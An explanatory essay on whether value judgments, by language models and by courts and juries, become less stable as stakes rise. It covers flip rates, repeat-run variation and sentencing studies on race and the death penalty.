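# Do AI value judgments become less stable as the stakes of the decision rise?

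## What is being asked: stakes, irrelevant factors and stability

A value judgment is a decision about what someone deserves, what ought to happen, or which of two goods should give way to the other. Facts inform it but do not settle it alone. Judges and doctors make such judgments in their work. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in effect make them too when someone asks them to recommend a criminal sentence or say who was in the wrong in a quarrel. A judgment is stable to the extent that it stays the same when nothing that ought to matter has changed. People have long asked whether courts' judgments remain as stable when more depends on them, and have more recently asked the same about language models.

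A matched pair is two versions of a case that differ only in one irrelevant factor. For example, two files might describe a man of thirty with one earlier conviction who stole a coat, and differ only in that he is white in one and Black in the other. The choice is between probation and six months in jail. If one man gets probation and the other gets jail, the decision has flipped. A higher-stakes pair might describe a man of the same age and record who shot a shop clerk dead, where the choice is between life imprisonment and death, and again only his race differs. One flip in either pair proves very little, but with a few hundred pairs of each kind, an experimenter can test whether the decision flips more often in the murder cases than in the theft cases.

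### Stakes, irrelevant factors and close cases

The murder files have higher stakes than the theft files, meaning that more good or harm depends on the decision. Experimenters can raise the stakes in two ways. They can raise the severity, or how grave the matter in the case is, by replacing a theft with a murder, for example. This requires rewriting the facts, so other things may change along with the gravity. Or they can keep the facts the same and add announced consequences, which state what will follow from the verdict. One version might tell a model that a court will act on its answer tonight, and the other that the case is a classroom exercise.

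An irrelevant factor is a feature that should make no difference to a decision under the standard governing it. In legal decisions, it is usually called an extralegal factor. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a federal sentence must reflect the seriousness of the offense, so severity is a proper reason for a heavier sentence. The guidelines must also be neutral as to the defendant's race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, which makes these irrelevant factors.

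The duty of neutrality in that statute binds the Commission, which writes the guidelines, and not the judge who passes sentence. The clearest authority on the judge's own decision is the Supreme Court, which in 2017 reopened the case of Duane Buck, whom a Texas jury had sentenced to death after hearing that Black people are statistically more likely to commit violent crimes. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court, citing racial bias, reopens the case* (2017), Chief Justice John Roberts told the courtroom, "Our laws punish people for what they do, not for who they are." The guidelines generally leave out a defendant's education and work record, but a judge may still weigh them, so a flip after a change of job is weaker evidence of a fault than a flip after a change of race.

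Outside the law, there is often no statute that says which factors are irrelevant, so experimenters have to argue that a factor is. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. They excluded passages about events such as a death in the family, because a bereavement might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. Wording is another candidate, since telling a model that 95% of patients survived an operation gives it the same information as telling it that 5% died.

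A case is close when its relevant facts leave it near the line between two outcomes. Closeness doesn't depend on severity, so even a dispute over a parking fine can be close. One of the collections of scenarios that Shaw and colleagues used includes a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, and another between respecting and refusing a relative's wish for assisted suicide. A life may be at stake in both, but the collection classes the first as clear and the second as ambiguous.

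### Flip rate and repeat-run variation

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the two versions receive different decisions. Because a language model's output is partly random, a decision may also change when the identical case is submitted again. The share of decisions that change this way is called repeat-run variation, and the flip rate must be interpreted against it.

It can be large. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a model through sixteen invented patient cases ten times each, without altering a character of the cases or the instructions. Two runs of the same case disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for whether to escalate to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to flag caution over a controlled drug, a question for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models the overall rate ran from 2.5% to 23.7%. Someone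 who had swapped the patients' race and found flips in 8% of cases would have had no ground, from that number alone, for blaming race. Yet auditors of medical models rarely make the comparison, as Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

An invented example shows why a study of stakes should also measure how often decisions change when the same file is resubmitted. Suppose a model judges 200 pairs of theft files and 200 pairs of murder files, where the files in each pair differ only in the defendant's race. Its decision flips within 16 of the theft pairs (8%) and 36 of the murder pairs (18%), which looks like racial bias more than doubling with severity. But when the experimenter resubmits every file unchanged, the decision changes for 6% of the theft files and 16% of the murder files. Subtracting these rates leaves two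 percentage points in each group. The model is much less repeatable on murder than on theft, but race adds no more to the flips in one group than in the other.

Two points may sound trivial, and here the arithmetic is misleading. Bellibatlu and colleagues work out what a flip rate contains when the decision is a yes or a no. Let *p* be the chance of the heavier sentence when the defendant is white, and *q* the chance when he is Black. The two versions disagree with probability

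*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)².

The bracket on the right is the sum of the two versions' repeat-run variation, so half of it is their average. Race adds only the square of its effect. If race shifts every case by the same amount, an excess of two percentage points means that it moves the chance of the heavier sentence by about 14 points, since 0.14 squared is roughly 0.02.

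The formula has an awkward consequence for any comparison across severity. Let race raise the chance of the heavier sentence by ten points in two cases, from 2% to 12% in a fairly clear one and from 45% to 55% in a close one:

| | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the heavier sentence, white defendant | 2% | 45% |
| Chance of the heavier sentence, Black defendant | 12% | 55% |
| Average repeat-run variation | 12.5% | 49.5% |
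| Expected flip rate | 13.5% | 50.5% |
| Excess, in percentage points | 1 | 1 |

The effect of race is the same size in both columns, but the flip rate is nearly four times as high in the second. If the murder files in an experiment happen to be closer calls than the theft files, the raw flip rate will rise with severity even though the effect of race has not changed.

A flip rate no higher than repeat-run variation therefore does not show that a model is fair. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested eleven models and found that changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, while harmless changes to punctuation or a single synonym flipped about 5%. This rules out a large, general sensitivity to names, but small shifts, or large ones in a few cases, could still go undetected.

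The direction of the flips helps show whether race has an effect. If it has none, the flips in the murder pairs should go against the Black defendant about as often as against the white one, so a split of 30 to 6 would be hard to attribute to chance. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a study of models sentencing from real Chinese case documents, accordingly reports inconsistency and bias as separate measures. Counting directions can still miss effects that run opposite ways in different cases, because they can cancel out.

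None of these measures shows whether a decision was right. For example, a model that gave every defendant the maximum sentence would have a flip rate of zero. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which uses a flip rate to study models that grade other models' answers, also notes that the rate measures stability, not correctness.

### Level, slope, and stakes as the irrelevant factor

With these measures in hand it is possible to pull apart three claims that people often run together.

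One claim is that AI value judgments are unstable when the stakes are high. An experimenter can test this with high-stakes cases alone, as Basu and Chakraborty did. Their test covers ten areas they class as high-stakes, including criminal justice, lending and medical treatment. Because it does not compare these with trivial decisions, it cannot show whether the flip rates would be different for those.

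A claim about a slope says that judgments in grave matters are less stable than judgments in minor ones. It needs both kinds of case and a fair comparison between them. Level and slope can come apart completely. A model that flips on a fifth of theft pairs and a fifth of murder pairs has a high level and no slope. A model that flips on 1% of thefts and 4% of murders has a slope, at a level that many users might tolerate. (Both examples assume that repeat-run variation has already been dealt with.)

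The remaining claim treats stakes as the irrelevant factor. To test it, the experimenter leaves race out, changes the stakes, keeps everything that bears on the right answer the same, and checks whether the decision changes. For example, whether a blurred photograph shows the defendant's car does not depend on whether the charge is theft or murder. A model might treat Black and white defendants identically in every file, so that the influence of race does not grow with the stakes, and still read the photograph differently when the charge is murder. Such evidence shows that stakes can change a verdict, but not that race or wording has more influence when stakes are high.

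### When a changed verdict is no fault

Severity is very often a good reason to decide differently, and a test that doesn't account for this will count sound judgment as instability. Professional confidentiality rules, for example, include written exceptions for serious harm. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) require a lawyer to keep a client's information private but allow disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. *Confidentiality*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, likewise allows disclosure without consent, in very exceptional circumstances, to prevent a serious crime such as murder. A lawyer who stays silent about a client's plan to dodge a debt but reveals a plan to kill is applying one rule consistently.

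A test of whether stakes wrongly change a judgment therefore has to hold the governing rule fixed. The low-stakes and high-stakes versions must fall on the same side of the rule's threshold, so that the rule gives the same answer to both. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026), a set of professional dilemmas for language models, follows this design. Where an exception to confidentiality depends on the seriousness of the harm, neither version crosses the threshold. This takes some care because a rule may also leave the decision open. The Missouri exception permits a lawyer to speak but does not require it, so beyond the threshold two lawyers could act in opposite ways without either breaking the rule.

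Announced consequences raise the same issue less obviously. Someone might defend a model that becomes more reluctant to convict when told that the penalty is death, by arguing that irreversible decisions require more proof. That defense fails if the instructions set one standard of proof for every charge, because the announcement should then change nothing. If the instructions leave the standard to the decision-maker, more caution may be reasonable.

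Changing the crime to raise the stakes can also change whether a factor is relevant. Hu and colleagues studied whether a defendant's occupation affects the sentence a model gives, and they excluded cases such as bribe-taking, where Chinese law may make occupation relevant. A difference in flip rates between minor and grave crimes is evidence about bias only if the factor is irrelevant to both.

### Why the human evidence comes from courts

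Most of what is known about stakes and bias in human decisions comes from sentencing, largely because courts keep detailed records. U.S. federal law requires a report on each sentence within 30 days, including the judgment, the charging document and the written reasons. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*, the Commission received documentation on 66,662 cases for fiscal year 2025, and its datafile gives the sentence, demographic variables and the full range of guideline decisions for each case. Researchers can therefore compare severity, outcome and extralegal factors for tens of thousands of people. Hu and colleagues drew their cases from a comparable Chinese collection of 15,919 court documents, for which legal experts had labeled 155 extralegal factors.

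These records have gaps that an experiment with a language model avoids. Researchers can't observe what sentence a white defendant would have received if he were Black, so they have to compare different defendants and adjust statistically for their other differences. They also can't measure how much a judge's decision would vary if the same case were repeated, because the judge would remember it. The Commission does not routinely code the strength of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell close cases from clear ones.

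Partly because of that last gap, three rival answers remain open. Under the liberation hypothesis, gravity reduces bias, and extralegal factors matter most where weak evidence or a less serious offense leaves the decision-maker free to choose. The opposite answer is that race and other extralegal factors weigh most heavily in the most serious cases. Under the threshold model, bias occurs in close cases whatever their gravity, so any relationship between gravity and bias should disappear once researchers compare thefts and murders that are equally close.

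## The view that serious cases leave less room for bias

The liberation hypothesis began as an explanation of why juries acquit people a judge would have convicted. For *The American Jury* (1966), the law professor Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel surveyed more than 500 American judges about over 3,000 criminal trials. The judges gave the verdict they would have reached and, when the jury had decided differently, explained why they thought it had. Judge and jury agreed in about three-quarters of the trials, and when they disagreed the jury was usually more lenient. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54% of the disagreements to different readings of the evidence and 40% to the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law.

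Kalven and Zeisel wrote that a close case lets the jury respond to sentiment by "liberating it from the discipline of the evidence." When the prosecution has overwhelming proof, or almost none, only one verdict is defensible, and a juror who dislikes it would have to openly defy the law to avoid it. When the proof is mixed, a juror can defend either verdict as an honest reading of the facts, so sympathy for the defendant can decide which one the juror chooses.

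This argument concerns proof of guilt, not gravity, so it applies to a doubtful shoplifting as much as to a doubtful murder.

The idea has held up fairly well in that original form. For *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, Reskin and Visher (1986) interviewed 331 jurors from 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis and asked what each had thought of the defendant's guilt before deliberating. Observers at the trials recorded the hard evidence, such as a recovered weapon or an injury to the victim. Jurors were less inclined to believe a man guilty if he had a job, or if they thought the woman had been careless or had a poor moral character. These factors mattered mostly in trials with little hard evidence.

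A weakness of the original survey was that Kalven and Zeisel relied on judges' accounts of what had moved the jurors. Farrell and Givelber had questionnaires from both judges and jurors in 289 felony trials in four cities. Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 9.5% of the trials that the judge rated as clear and in 23.3% of those the judge rated as close. By the jurors' own ratings, the figures were 3.6% and 30.6%, but jurors who have just acquitted someone have a reason to call the case close. The severity of the charge made no significant difference to the pattern of verdicts. Farrell and Givelber also found that extralegal factors affected judges as well as juries, and concluded that the pattern was more complex than the hypothesis suggests.

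### From doubtful guilt to lesser offenses

Later researchers extended the idea from verdicts to sentences, and looked at the seriousness of the case instead of the evidence. In the version that Hester and Hartman (2017) state in *Conditional race disparities in criminal sentencing*, judges feel they have little choice but to punish severely when the crime is very serious or the criminal record is very long, whoever the offender is. On this view, judges can see several reasonable sentences when the offense is less serious and the record is short, so race has more opportunity to influence which one they choose. Other researchers have applied the hypothesis to police use of force, parole decisions and even capital trials. Bjerregaard (2017) applied it to capital trials in North Carolina in *A further examination of the liberation hypothesis in capital murder trials*.

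Unlike the original argument, the extension has to assume that the right sentence is clearer when the crime is serious. This is plausible for the choice between prison and probation, since hardly any judge would give an armed robber probation. It is much less plausible for the length of the term. The law usually allows a wider range of sentences for a serious crime than for a petty one, so a judge may have more freedom in choosing between eight and twenty years than between two and six months. If this reasoning is right, race should have less effect on whether a judge imprisons someone when the crime is serious, but there is less reason to expect a smaller effect on the length of the sentence.

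Judges' freedom also doesn't explain why they would use it against Black defendants in particular. Kalven and Zeisel's jurors mostly used theirs to be lenient. To explain this, some researchers add the focal concerns account, which Hester and Hartman summarize. It holds that judges weigh blame, danger to the public and practical limits such as jail space, usually with little information, and fall back on stereotypes, especially of young minority men. But a stereotype about violence could just as well harm defendants more in violent cases, and Hester and Hartman acknowledge that it may work against the general tendency they were looking for.

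### Tests in sentencing records

Cassia Spohn and Jerry Cederblom published an early test of the hypothesis in 1991, using cases from Detroit. With one exception, race affected the decision to imprison only in less serious cases. This fits the hypothesis, and the argument for extending it is strongest for that decision. They found no such pattern for sentence length, where the argument is weakest.

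Hester and Hartman ran a larger test in South Carolina. They chose the state because it had no sentencing guidelines, which left judges plenty of discretion that race could influence. Their data cover 17,671 people sentenced in fiscal year 2001 for felonies and serious misdemeanors, of whom 62% were Black and the rest white. They graded offenses on five levels, from misdemeanors carrying more than a year in prison to the most serious felonies, and criminal records on another five, from none to extensive. They also adjusted for the number and type of offenses, mandatory minimum terms, age, sex, and whether the defendant went to trial.

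Sentences are awkward to analyze because most of these people (63%) received no prison time at all, while a few received life. Hester and Hartman used a hurdle model, which treats sentencing as two decisions. One part estimates the chance that the judge imposes no prison term. The other estimates the number of months for those who do go to prison:

Pr(*y* = 0) = *π*

Pr(*y* = *k*) = (1 − *π*) × *f*(*k*) / (1 − *f*(0)), for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

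Here *y* is the sentence in months, *π* is the chance of no prison term, and *f* is the negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for counts that vary a great deal. Dividing by 1 − *f*(0) takes out the zeros, since everyone in this part of the model received at least a month. Race, severity and criminal record enter both parts, and the model lets the effect of race grow or shrink as severity and record rise. The liberation hypothesis predicts that it shrinks with both, for both decisions. That gives four chances to confirm it, and two of the four did:

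| | Whether to imprison | Length of the prison term |
|---|---|---|
| As severity rises | No significant change in the effect of race | Black offenders get about 2 months more for lesser offenses, and about a year less for the gravest |
| As criminal record lengthens | Black offenders are 7 percentage points likelier to go to prison with little or no record, and equally likely with the longest records | No significant change in the effect of race |

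In South Carolina, Black offenders were on average 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison than comparable white offenders. This gap did not clearly narrow when the charge was more serious, though the estimate leaned slightly in that direction. It did narrow for offenders with long records. Hester and Hartman say their results agree with Detroit's, because support was stronger for the decision to imprison. For severity alone, however, the results are roughly the reverse of what the extended argument predicts. Severity affected the racial gap in sentence length, where it should constrain judges least, but not the gap in the decision to imprison.

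The finding on length also deserves a closer look. In the fitted model, being Black changes the logarithm of the expected term by

0.39 − 0.11*s*,

where *s* is the severity level from 1 to 5. At level 1 this comes to 0.28, or a term roughly a third longer. It crosses zero between levels 3 and 4, and at level 5 it is −0.16, or a term about 15% shorter. The model assumes that the effect changes by the same step at every level. Only 8% of the cases were at level 5, against 46% at level 2, so the apparent advantage for Black offenders in the gravest cases may owe something to a straight line drawn through the lesser ones. Hester and Hartman themselves treat it with caution because its margin of error is very wide.

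Bias could produce a race gap that closes as crimes become more serious. Most violent crime is between people of the same race. If courts value Black victims less, they will punish crimes against them less severely, and most of the offenders who benefit will be Black. The South Carolina data don't include information about victims, so the closing gap could mean either that bias has disappeared or that bias against Black victims has offset bias against Black offenders.

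Newer tests have not settled the matter. In *Interacting Race/Ethnicity and Legal Factors on Sentencing Decision*, Jordan and Bowman (2022) applied the same kind of model to Pennsylvania sentences from 2009 to 2016, using the state's scores for the gravity of the offense and the prior record. They found some support for the hypothesis and concluded that race probably interacts with several factors at once.

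Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2024), in *Sentencing Disparities in US Terrorism Prosecutions, 2001-2018*, found evidence mostly against this view. They studied 825 terrorism defendants and sorted their crimes into six levels of severity, from fraud and false statements up to murder. Some of the clearest disparities were at the second-highest level, which includes attempted murder and most terrorist plots. There, foreign nationals received sentences about 20 years longer than native-born citizens did, after adjustment for race, ideology and going to trial. At the lowest level, their sentences were about four years shorter. The second-highest level is broad and may include crimes that differ in gravity, so part of the 20-year gap could be deserved. After adjustment, Black defendants received significantly longer sentences than white defendants only at the third level.

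A finding of "some support" for this view is weak evidence, partly because there are many ways to obtain it. A typical study looks at two decisions, two measures of seriousness and often several racial groups. Earlier tests that Hester and Hartman review found support in some cities but not others, or for some combinations of offender, crime and outcome. With that many combinations, a few are likely to fit by chance. Repeated support for the same combination would be persuasive, but the results from Detroit and South Carolina, at least, did not show it.

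### Why a smaller gap may not mean less bias

Even if a future study reliably found that racial gaps in sentencing shrink as crimes become more serious, it would be hard to conclude that judges become fairer, because three other things could produce the same pattern.

Prosecutors choose the charges before a judge sees the case. In an invented example, 100 white and 100 Black people commit robbery, and half the robberies in each group are brutal. Prosecutors accept a plea to a lesser crime in 40 of the milder white cases but only 10 of the milder Black ones. Judges then ignore race and give everyone convicted of robbery ten years if it was brutal and five if it was not. The 60 white robbers average 9.2 years and the 90 Black robbers 7.8. The only bias was the prosecutors' bias against Black robbers, but someone who had only the sentencing records would conclude that courts favor them.

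Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk compared what the authorities first alleged against each terrorism defendant with the crime a court eventually convicted him of. The reduction from allegation to conviction was larger on average for White defendants than for Black, Hispanic, and Middle Eastern or South Asian ones. Race no longer predicted the reduction once the analysis took account of ideology and other factors, but defendants with anti-government motives still received markedly larger reductions than jihadis. Bias at the charging stage is therefore a real possibility, though these data do not establish that it is racial. Omori, Early and Torres (2025), in *A theoretical and empirical critique of racial innocence in sentencing*, argue more generally against studying one decision in isolation. They compared narrow samples with samples drawn across several stages, and individual-level with neighborhood-level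 analysis. Racial inequalities in incarceration were twice as large under the approach they favor, but because that approach changes more than the sample, we can't infer how much of the doubling comes from charging.

The law may also leave no room for a gap. In South Carolina, 34 offense codes carried a prison term that judges could not suspend. If a statute requires prison, Black and white offenders will go to prison equally often, whatever the judge thinks of them. Sentencing guidelines can have a similar but weaker effect. Arithmetic also limits the gap among the longest sentences. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk found no significant disparities at their highest level, but they counted both life and death sentences as 50 years and the average at that level was 47.5, so a large disparity was hardly possible.

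This objection affects whether the pattern found in judges should also be expected in language models. If the seriousness of a case makes judges more impartial, a model trained on human judgments might learn the same tendency. If the pattern instead arises because statutes limit judges' discretion, a model would have no such constraint unless someone wrote the statute into its instructions.

The remaining objection is that the scores for seriousness may themselves be biased. A criminal record reflects where the police looked and what prosecutors charged, as well as what a person did. Hester and Hartman cite research in Minnesota that found differences in criminal history accounted for two-thirds of the racial gap in the prison terms that the state's guidelines recommended. An analysis that adjusts for criminal history removes that part of the gap. This weakens the strongest result from South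 Carolina, that race ceased to matter for people with extensive records. If Black people acquire long records for less wrongdoing than white people do, imprisoning Black and white people with long records at the same rate is not equal treatment, even though the gap in the data is zero. Offense levels could have the same problem where prosecutors influence them.

I would not read these objections as showing that the liberation hypothesis is false.

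They can also hide a real effect. If judges imprison Black petty offenders in cases where they would release white ones, the Black petty offenders in prison will include more mild cases, which lowers their average term. The true gap in sentence length for lesser offenses could then be larger than the two months that Hester and Hartman measured.

### Whether people judge more carefully when more depends on it

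Another reason to expect stability in serious cases is that people may think harder when more depends on the answer. If bias comes from haste, higher stakes should reduce it even in a close case.

In *Cognitive Biases* (2021), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether higher stakes reduce bias among 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus. The experimenters then offered a randomly assigned bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130) for correct answers to two questions of a different type. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. Running the experiment in Kenya made the hundredfold increase affordable.

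The questions were standard ones on which people make predictable mistakes. One asked the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 shillings, but the intuitive answer is 10. Another asked how likely a woman with a positive breast cancer test was to have cancer, given the test's accuracy. The answer is about 8%, but people tend to guess far too high because they overlook how rare the disease is. Another was a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule.

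The most relevant task tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number they have just seen. Each student saw either a low number (19 or 20) or a high one (80 or 81), depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the quantity.

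Students spent about 40% longer on the questions with the large bonus than with the small one, but their performance improved little. Correct answers to the bat-and-ball type of question rose from about 38% to 48%, and no other task showed a statistically significant improvement. In the anchoring task, students who saw the high number gave estimates about 30 higher than students who saw the low one. The large bonus did not detectably shrink that difference, though the measurement is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of up to about a third. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and students to forecast the results. On average, they expected a larger effect, predicting that performance would improve by a quarter when the bonus went from small to large.

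Enke and colleagues think that most of these mistakes happen because people don't see the right way to approach the problem, and that extra effort doesn't help them see it. The exception fits this explanation. A little more care is enough there, because anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings will find that the bat and ball would then cost 120 in total. But checking doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease.

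Enke and colleagues chose these puzzles because they have an answer key, but there is no key for how many years a burglar deserves. The anchoring task applies best to sentencing, because one can see that a phone number should not affect the answer without knowing what the answer is. It works much like a set of matched pairs, with the phone number in place of race, and the bonus resembles announced consequences. The discouraging result is therefore evidence about whether higher stakes make people better at ignoring something irrelevant, but not about whether a murder is easier to judge fairly than a theft.

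A bonus also goes to the person who answers, whereas a juror gains nothing from a correct verdict and a wrong one harms somebody else. Responsibility for another person's life may make people more or less careful than a month's income does, and the Nairobi experiment can't show which.

Care helps only people who are trying to avoid the bias. A student who answers 10 shillings wants the right answer and loses money by missing it. A judge who believes that young Black men are dangerous may not regard that belief as a mistake, and could spend the extra time finding better arguments for the sentence he already had in mind. Enke and colleagues point out that large stakes often do change behavior when choices express what people want. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When the sums are large, players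 act more out of self-interest. Higher stakes can therefore change a value judgment without improving the reasoning behind it.

But in serious cases, courts also add lawyers, more time, discussion among jurors and the prospect of an appeal. A student alone at a screen has none of these. If serious cases do receive fairer judgments, these procedures are a more likely cause than individual effort.

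## The view that the gravest decisions let more bias in

In most American capital trials, jurors who have convicted someone of murder then choose between death and life in prison at a second hearing, called the penalty phase. People who think the gravest decisions are the most open to bias point to how unusual this choice is. The jurors have already decided what happened and must now decide whether the defendant deserves to die for it, with no range of prison terms to choose from.

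The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Turner v. Murray* (1986). A Virginia judge had refused to ask prospective jurors about racial prejudice, and the jury convicted a Black man of murdering a white storekeeper and sentenced him to death. The Court threw out the death sentence but let the conviction stand, although the same jury had reached both. Justice Byron White, writing for four of the justices, called the choice of sentence "highly subjective" and said it offered a "unique opportunity for racial prejudice to operate but remain undetected." An appeals court can detect that a jury convicted without proof much more easily than it can detect that a juror found a man undeserving of mercy because he was Black.

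Almost any fact about the defendant can bear on the choice. Pennsylvania law, for example, lets jurors count torture or payment for the killing against him, and his youth, emotional disturbance or minor part in the crime in his favor. The Supreme Court has long required states to let jurors consider nearly anything in a defendant's character or background as a reason for mercy. Jurors must decide for themselves how much each fact counts. They may see a violent childhood as an excuse for a white defendant but as a warning about a Black one. In *Mapping the Racial Bias of the White Male Capital Juror* (2011), Lynch and Haney had volunteers deliberate in small juries after a mock penalty phase. White men were significantly more likely than women and nonwhite jurors to sentence a Black defendant to death, and differences in how jurors evaluated the case explained part of the pattern.

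The argument also rests on emotion. White warned that the violent facts of a crime could easily stir up fear of Black people and incline a juror toward a death sentence. On this account, the worse the murder, the more prejudice can affect the decision. Sympathy for the victim may have a similar effect. The Capital Jury Project interviewed people who had served on capital juries, and an analysis of its data in The Jury Expert found that empathy with the victim influenced how white jurors saw Black defendants and how jurors used mitigating evidence.

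Defenders of the liberation hypothesis would agree with their opponents that bias can affect a decision only when the person making it has discretion. They see that discretion in petty crimes, where several sentences seem reasonable, while their opponents point to the penalty phase, where a juror can defend either answer.

Explaining bias by open moral choice leads to different predictions than explaining it by emotion. If bias enters because the moral question is open, it should be greater in sentencing than in deciding guilt, but no greater for a horrifying murder than for an ordinary one, since jurors face the same question in both. If it enters through fear and anger, it should grow with the horror of the facts. White's opinion also called the risk of prejudice especially serious because a death sentence is final, but that finality is no reason to expect more bias.

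### Severity among North Carolina murders

The main evidence from real trials that bias rises with severity comes from North Carolina. Bjerregaard and three colleagues studied a large sample of the state's capital murder trials between 1977 and 2009. They tested whether the effect of each combination of defendant's and victim's race depended on how severe the murder was. When the defendant was Black and the victim white, a death sentence was more likely at high levels of severity but less likely at lower levels.

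The effect changes with the severity of the case, and among the most severe cases it is the reverse of what the liberation hypothesis predicts. But Bjerregaard's team describe the overall pattern as complex. It also covers only the most serious crimes, since even the least severe of these cases were murders for which a jury could impose death.

The lower end is puzzling, because jurors biased against Black men who kill white people should not treat them more leniently at any level. One possible explanation is that prosecutors had already filtered the cases, as they can in ordinary sentencing. *Understanding The Influence Of Victim Gender In Death Penalty Cases* (Williams, Demuth and Holcomb, 2007) cites earlier research in which prosecutors generally wanted a more aggravated crime before seeking the death penalty for the killing of a Black victim.

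Suppose there are 40 less severe murders of white victims and 40 of Black victims, and the two groups are equally severe overall. Prosecutors seek death in all of the white-victim cases but only in the ten worst Black-victim cases. If jurors ignore race and sentence the eight worst killers in each group to death, they condemn 8 of the 40 defendants with white victims (20%) and 8 of the 10 with Black victims (80%). Someone who saw only these trials would conclude that jurors were more lenient when the victim was white. For the most severe murders, prosecutors may well seek death whatever the victim's race, so their choices would no longer hide any bias among jurors. A juror bias of constant strength could therefore appear to grow with severity, unless the severity score captured the differences among the less severe murders.

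Another analysis casts doubt on whether the victim's race mattered at all in these trials. In *A Critical Examination of the “White Victim Effect” and Death Penalty Decision-Making* (2014), Jennings, Richards and colleagues, including Bjerregaard, studied 1,113 cases from the same state and years. With a standard statistical adjustment, killers of white victims appeared more likely to receive death sentences. The team then used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely a case was to have a white victim, based on its other features, and compares cases with similar estimates. After they matched cases on about 50 features, the difference was no longer statistically significant, even for Black defendants. They concluded that the initial difference was a "case effect" and not a "race effect."

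Both results could be right. If killing a white person raises a Black defendant's chance of a death sentence by ten percentage points in the worse half of murders and lowers it by ten in the other half, an analysis that pools the two halves will find no average effect.

Matching may also have hidden some racial bias, because the 50 features included the aggravating and mitigating factors that the jury had accepted. A juror might believe that a defendant was mentally disturbed if his victim was Black, but not if his victim was white. Her bias would then affect which factors were accepted, and matching on those factors would hide it. Any severity score built from what jurors accepted would have the same problem.

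In February 2025, however, a North Carolina court found that racial bias had pervaded the death sentences of a prisoner named Bacote and others, the Death Penalty Information Center reports in *He Looks a Little Like the Defendant*. The court wrote that in Johnston County, Black defendants like Bacote had faced a 100 percent chance of a death sentence, while white defendants were more likely than not to get life. The court did not compare milder murders with worse ones, so its finding concerns the level of bias, not whether bias rises with the severity of the crime.

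### The same murder with a different maximum penalty

An experimenter can avoid the filtering problem by keeping the crime the same and changing only the penalty. Glaser, Martin and Kahn (2015), in *Possibility of death sentence has divergent effect on verdicts*, gave a nationally representative sample a summary of a triple-murder trial and asked for a verdict. They varied the defendant's race and whether the maximum penalty was death or life without parole. The table shows the share of respondents who voted to convict.

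| Maximum penalty | Black defendant | White defendant | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life without parole | 67.7% | 66.7% | 1.0 |
| Death | 80.0% | 55.1% | 24.9 |

This is the best single piece of evidence for the view because it shows bias increasing with the stakes under random assignment. When death was a possible sentence, respondents convicted white defendants less often and Black defendants more often. These shifts nearly cancelled out, leaving the average conviction rate at about 67%, so a researcher who had not varied race would have concluded that the penalty made no difference.

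The maximum penalty has no bearing on whether the man committed the murders, and judges tell jurors not to consider it, as Pacific Standard notes in *Another Injustice in the Criminal Justice System*. The reasons people give for expecting this result also don't explain it well. Respondents were deciding guilt, so they didn't face the open moral question of the penalty phase, and everyone read about the same three killings, so the facts were equally frightening in every version. Perhaps people want more proof before an irreversible punishment, but only for a defendant they identify with. That could explain why a mostly white group became more reluctant to convict white defendants, but not why it became more willing to convict Black ones.

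The sample of 276 adults, 85% of them white, was small for a comparison of four groups. The racial gap grew by about 24 points, but if the groups were of equal size, the margin of error runs from roughly 2 points to 46. Neither of the two shifts behind that growth is large enough on its own to rule out chance. Respondents also read a summary and did not deliberate with other jurors. Since life without parole is already a very grave penalty, the effect may be specific to the death penalty rather than a result of high stakes in general.

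### Defendants' faces

Two well-known lines of research report that a defendant's face is linked to whether he receives a death sentence, but they may not be further evidence that bias grows with the gravity of the decision.

Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues, in *Looking Deathworthy* (2006), studied Philadelphia cases from 1979 to 1999 that had reached the penalty phase. In 44 of them, a Black man had killed a white person. Fifty-one Stanford students, who did not know that the men were murderers, saw each man's photograph for four seconds and rated how stereotypically Black his face looked on a scale from 1 to 11. The analysis adjusted for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, the severity of the murder, the defendant's and victim's social standing, and the defendant's attractiveness. Of the men in the more stereotypical half, 57.5% had received death sentences, against 24.4% in the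 other half. With about 22 men in each half, the difference is around seven death sentences, and it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

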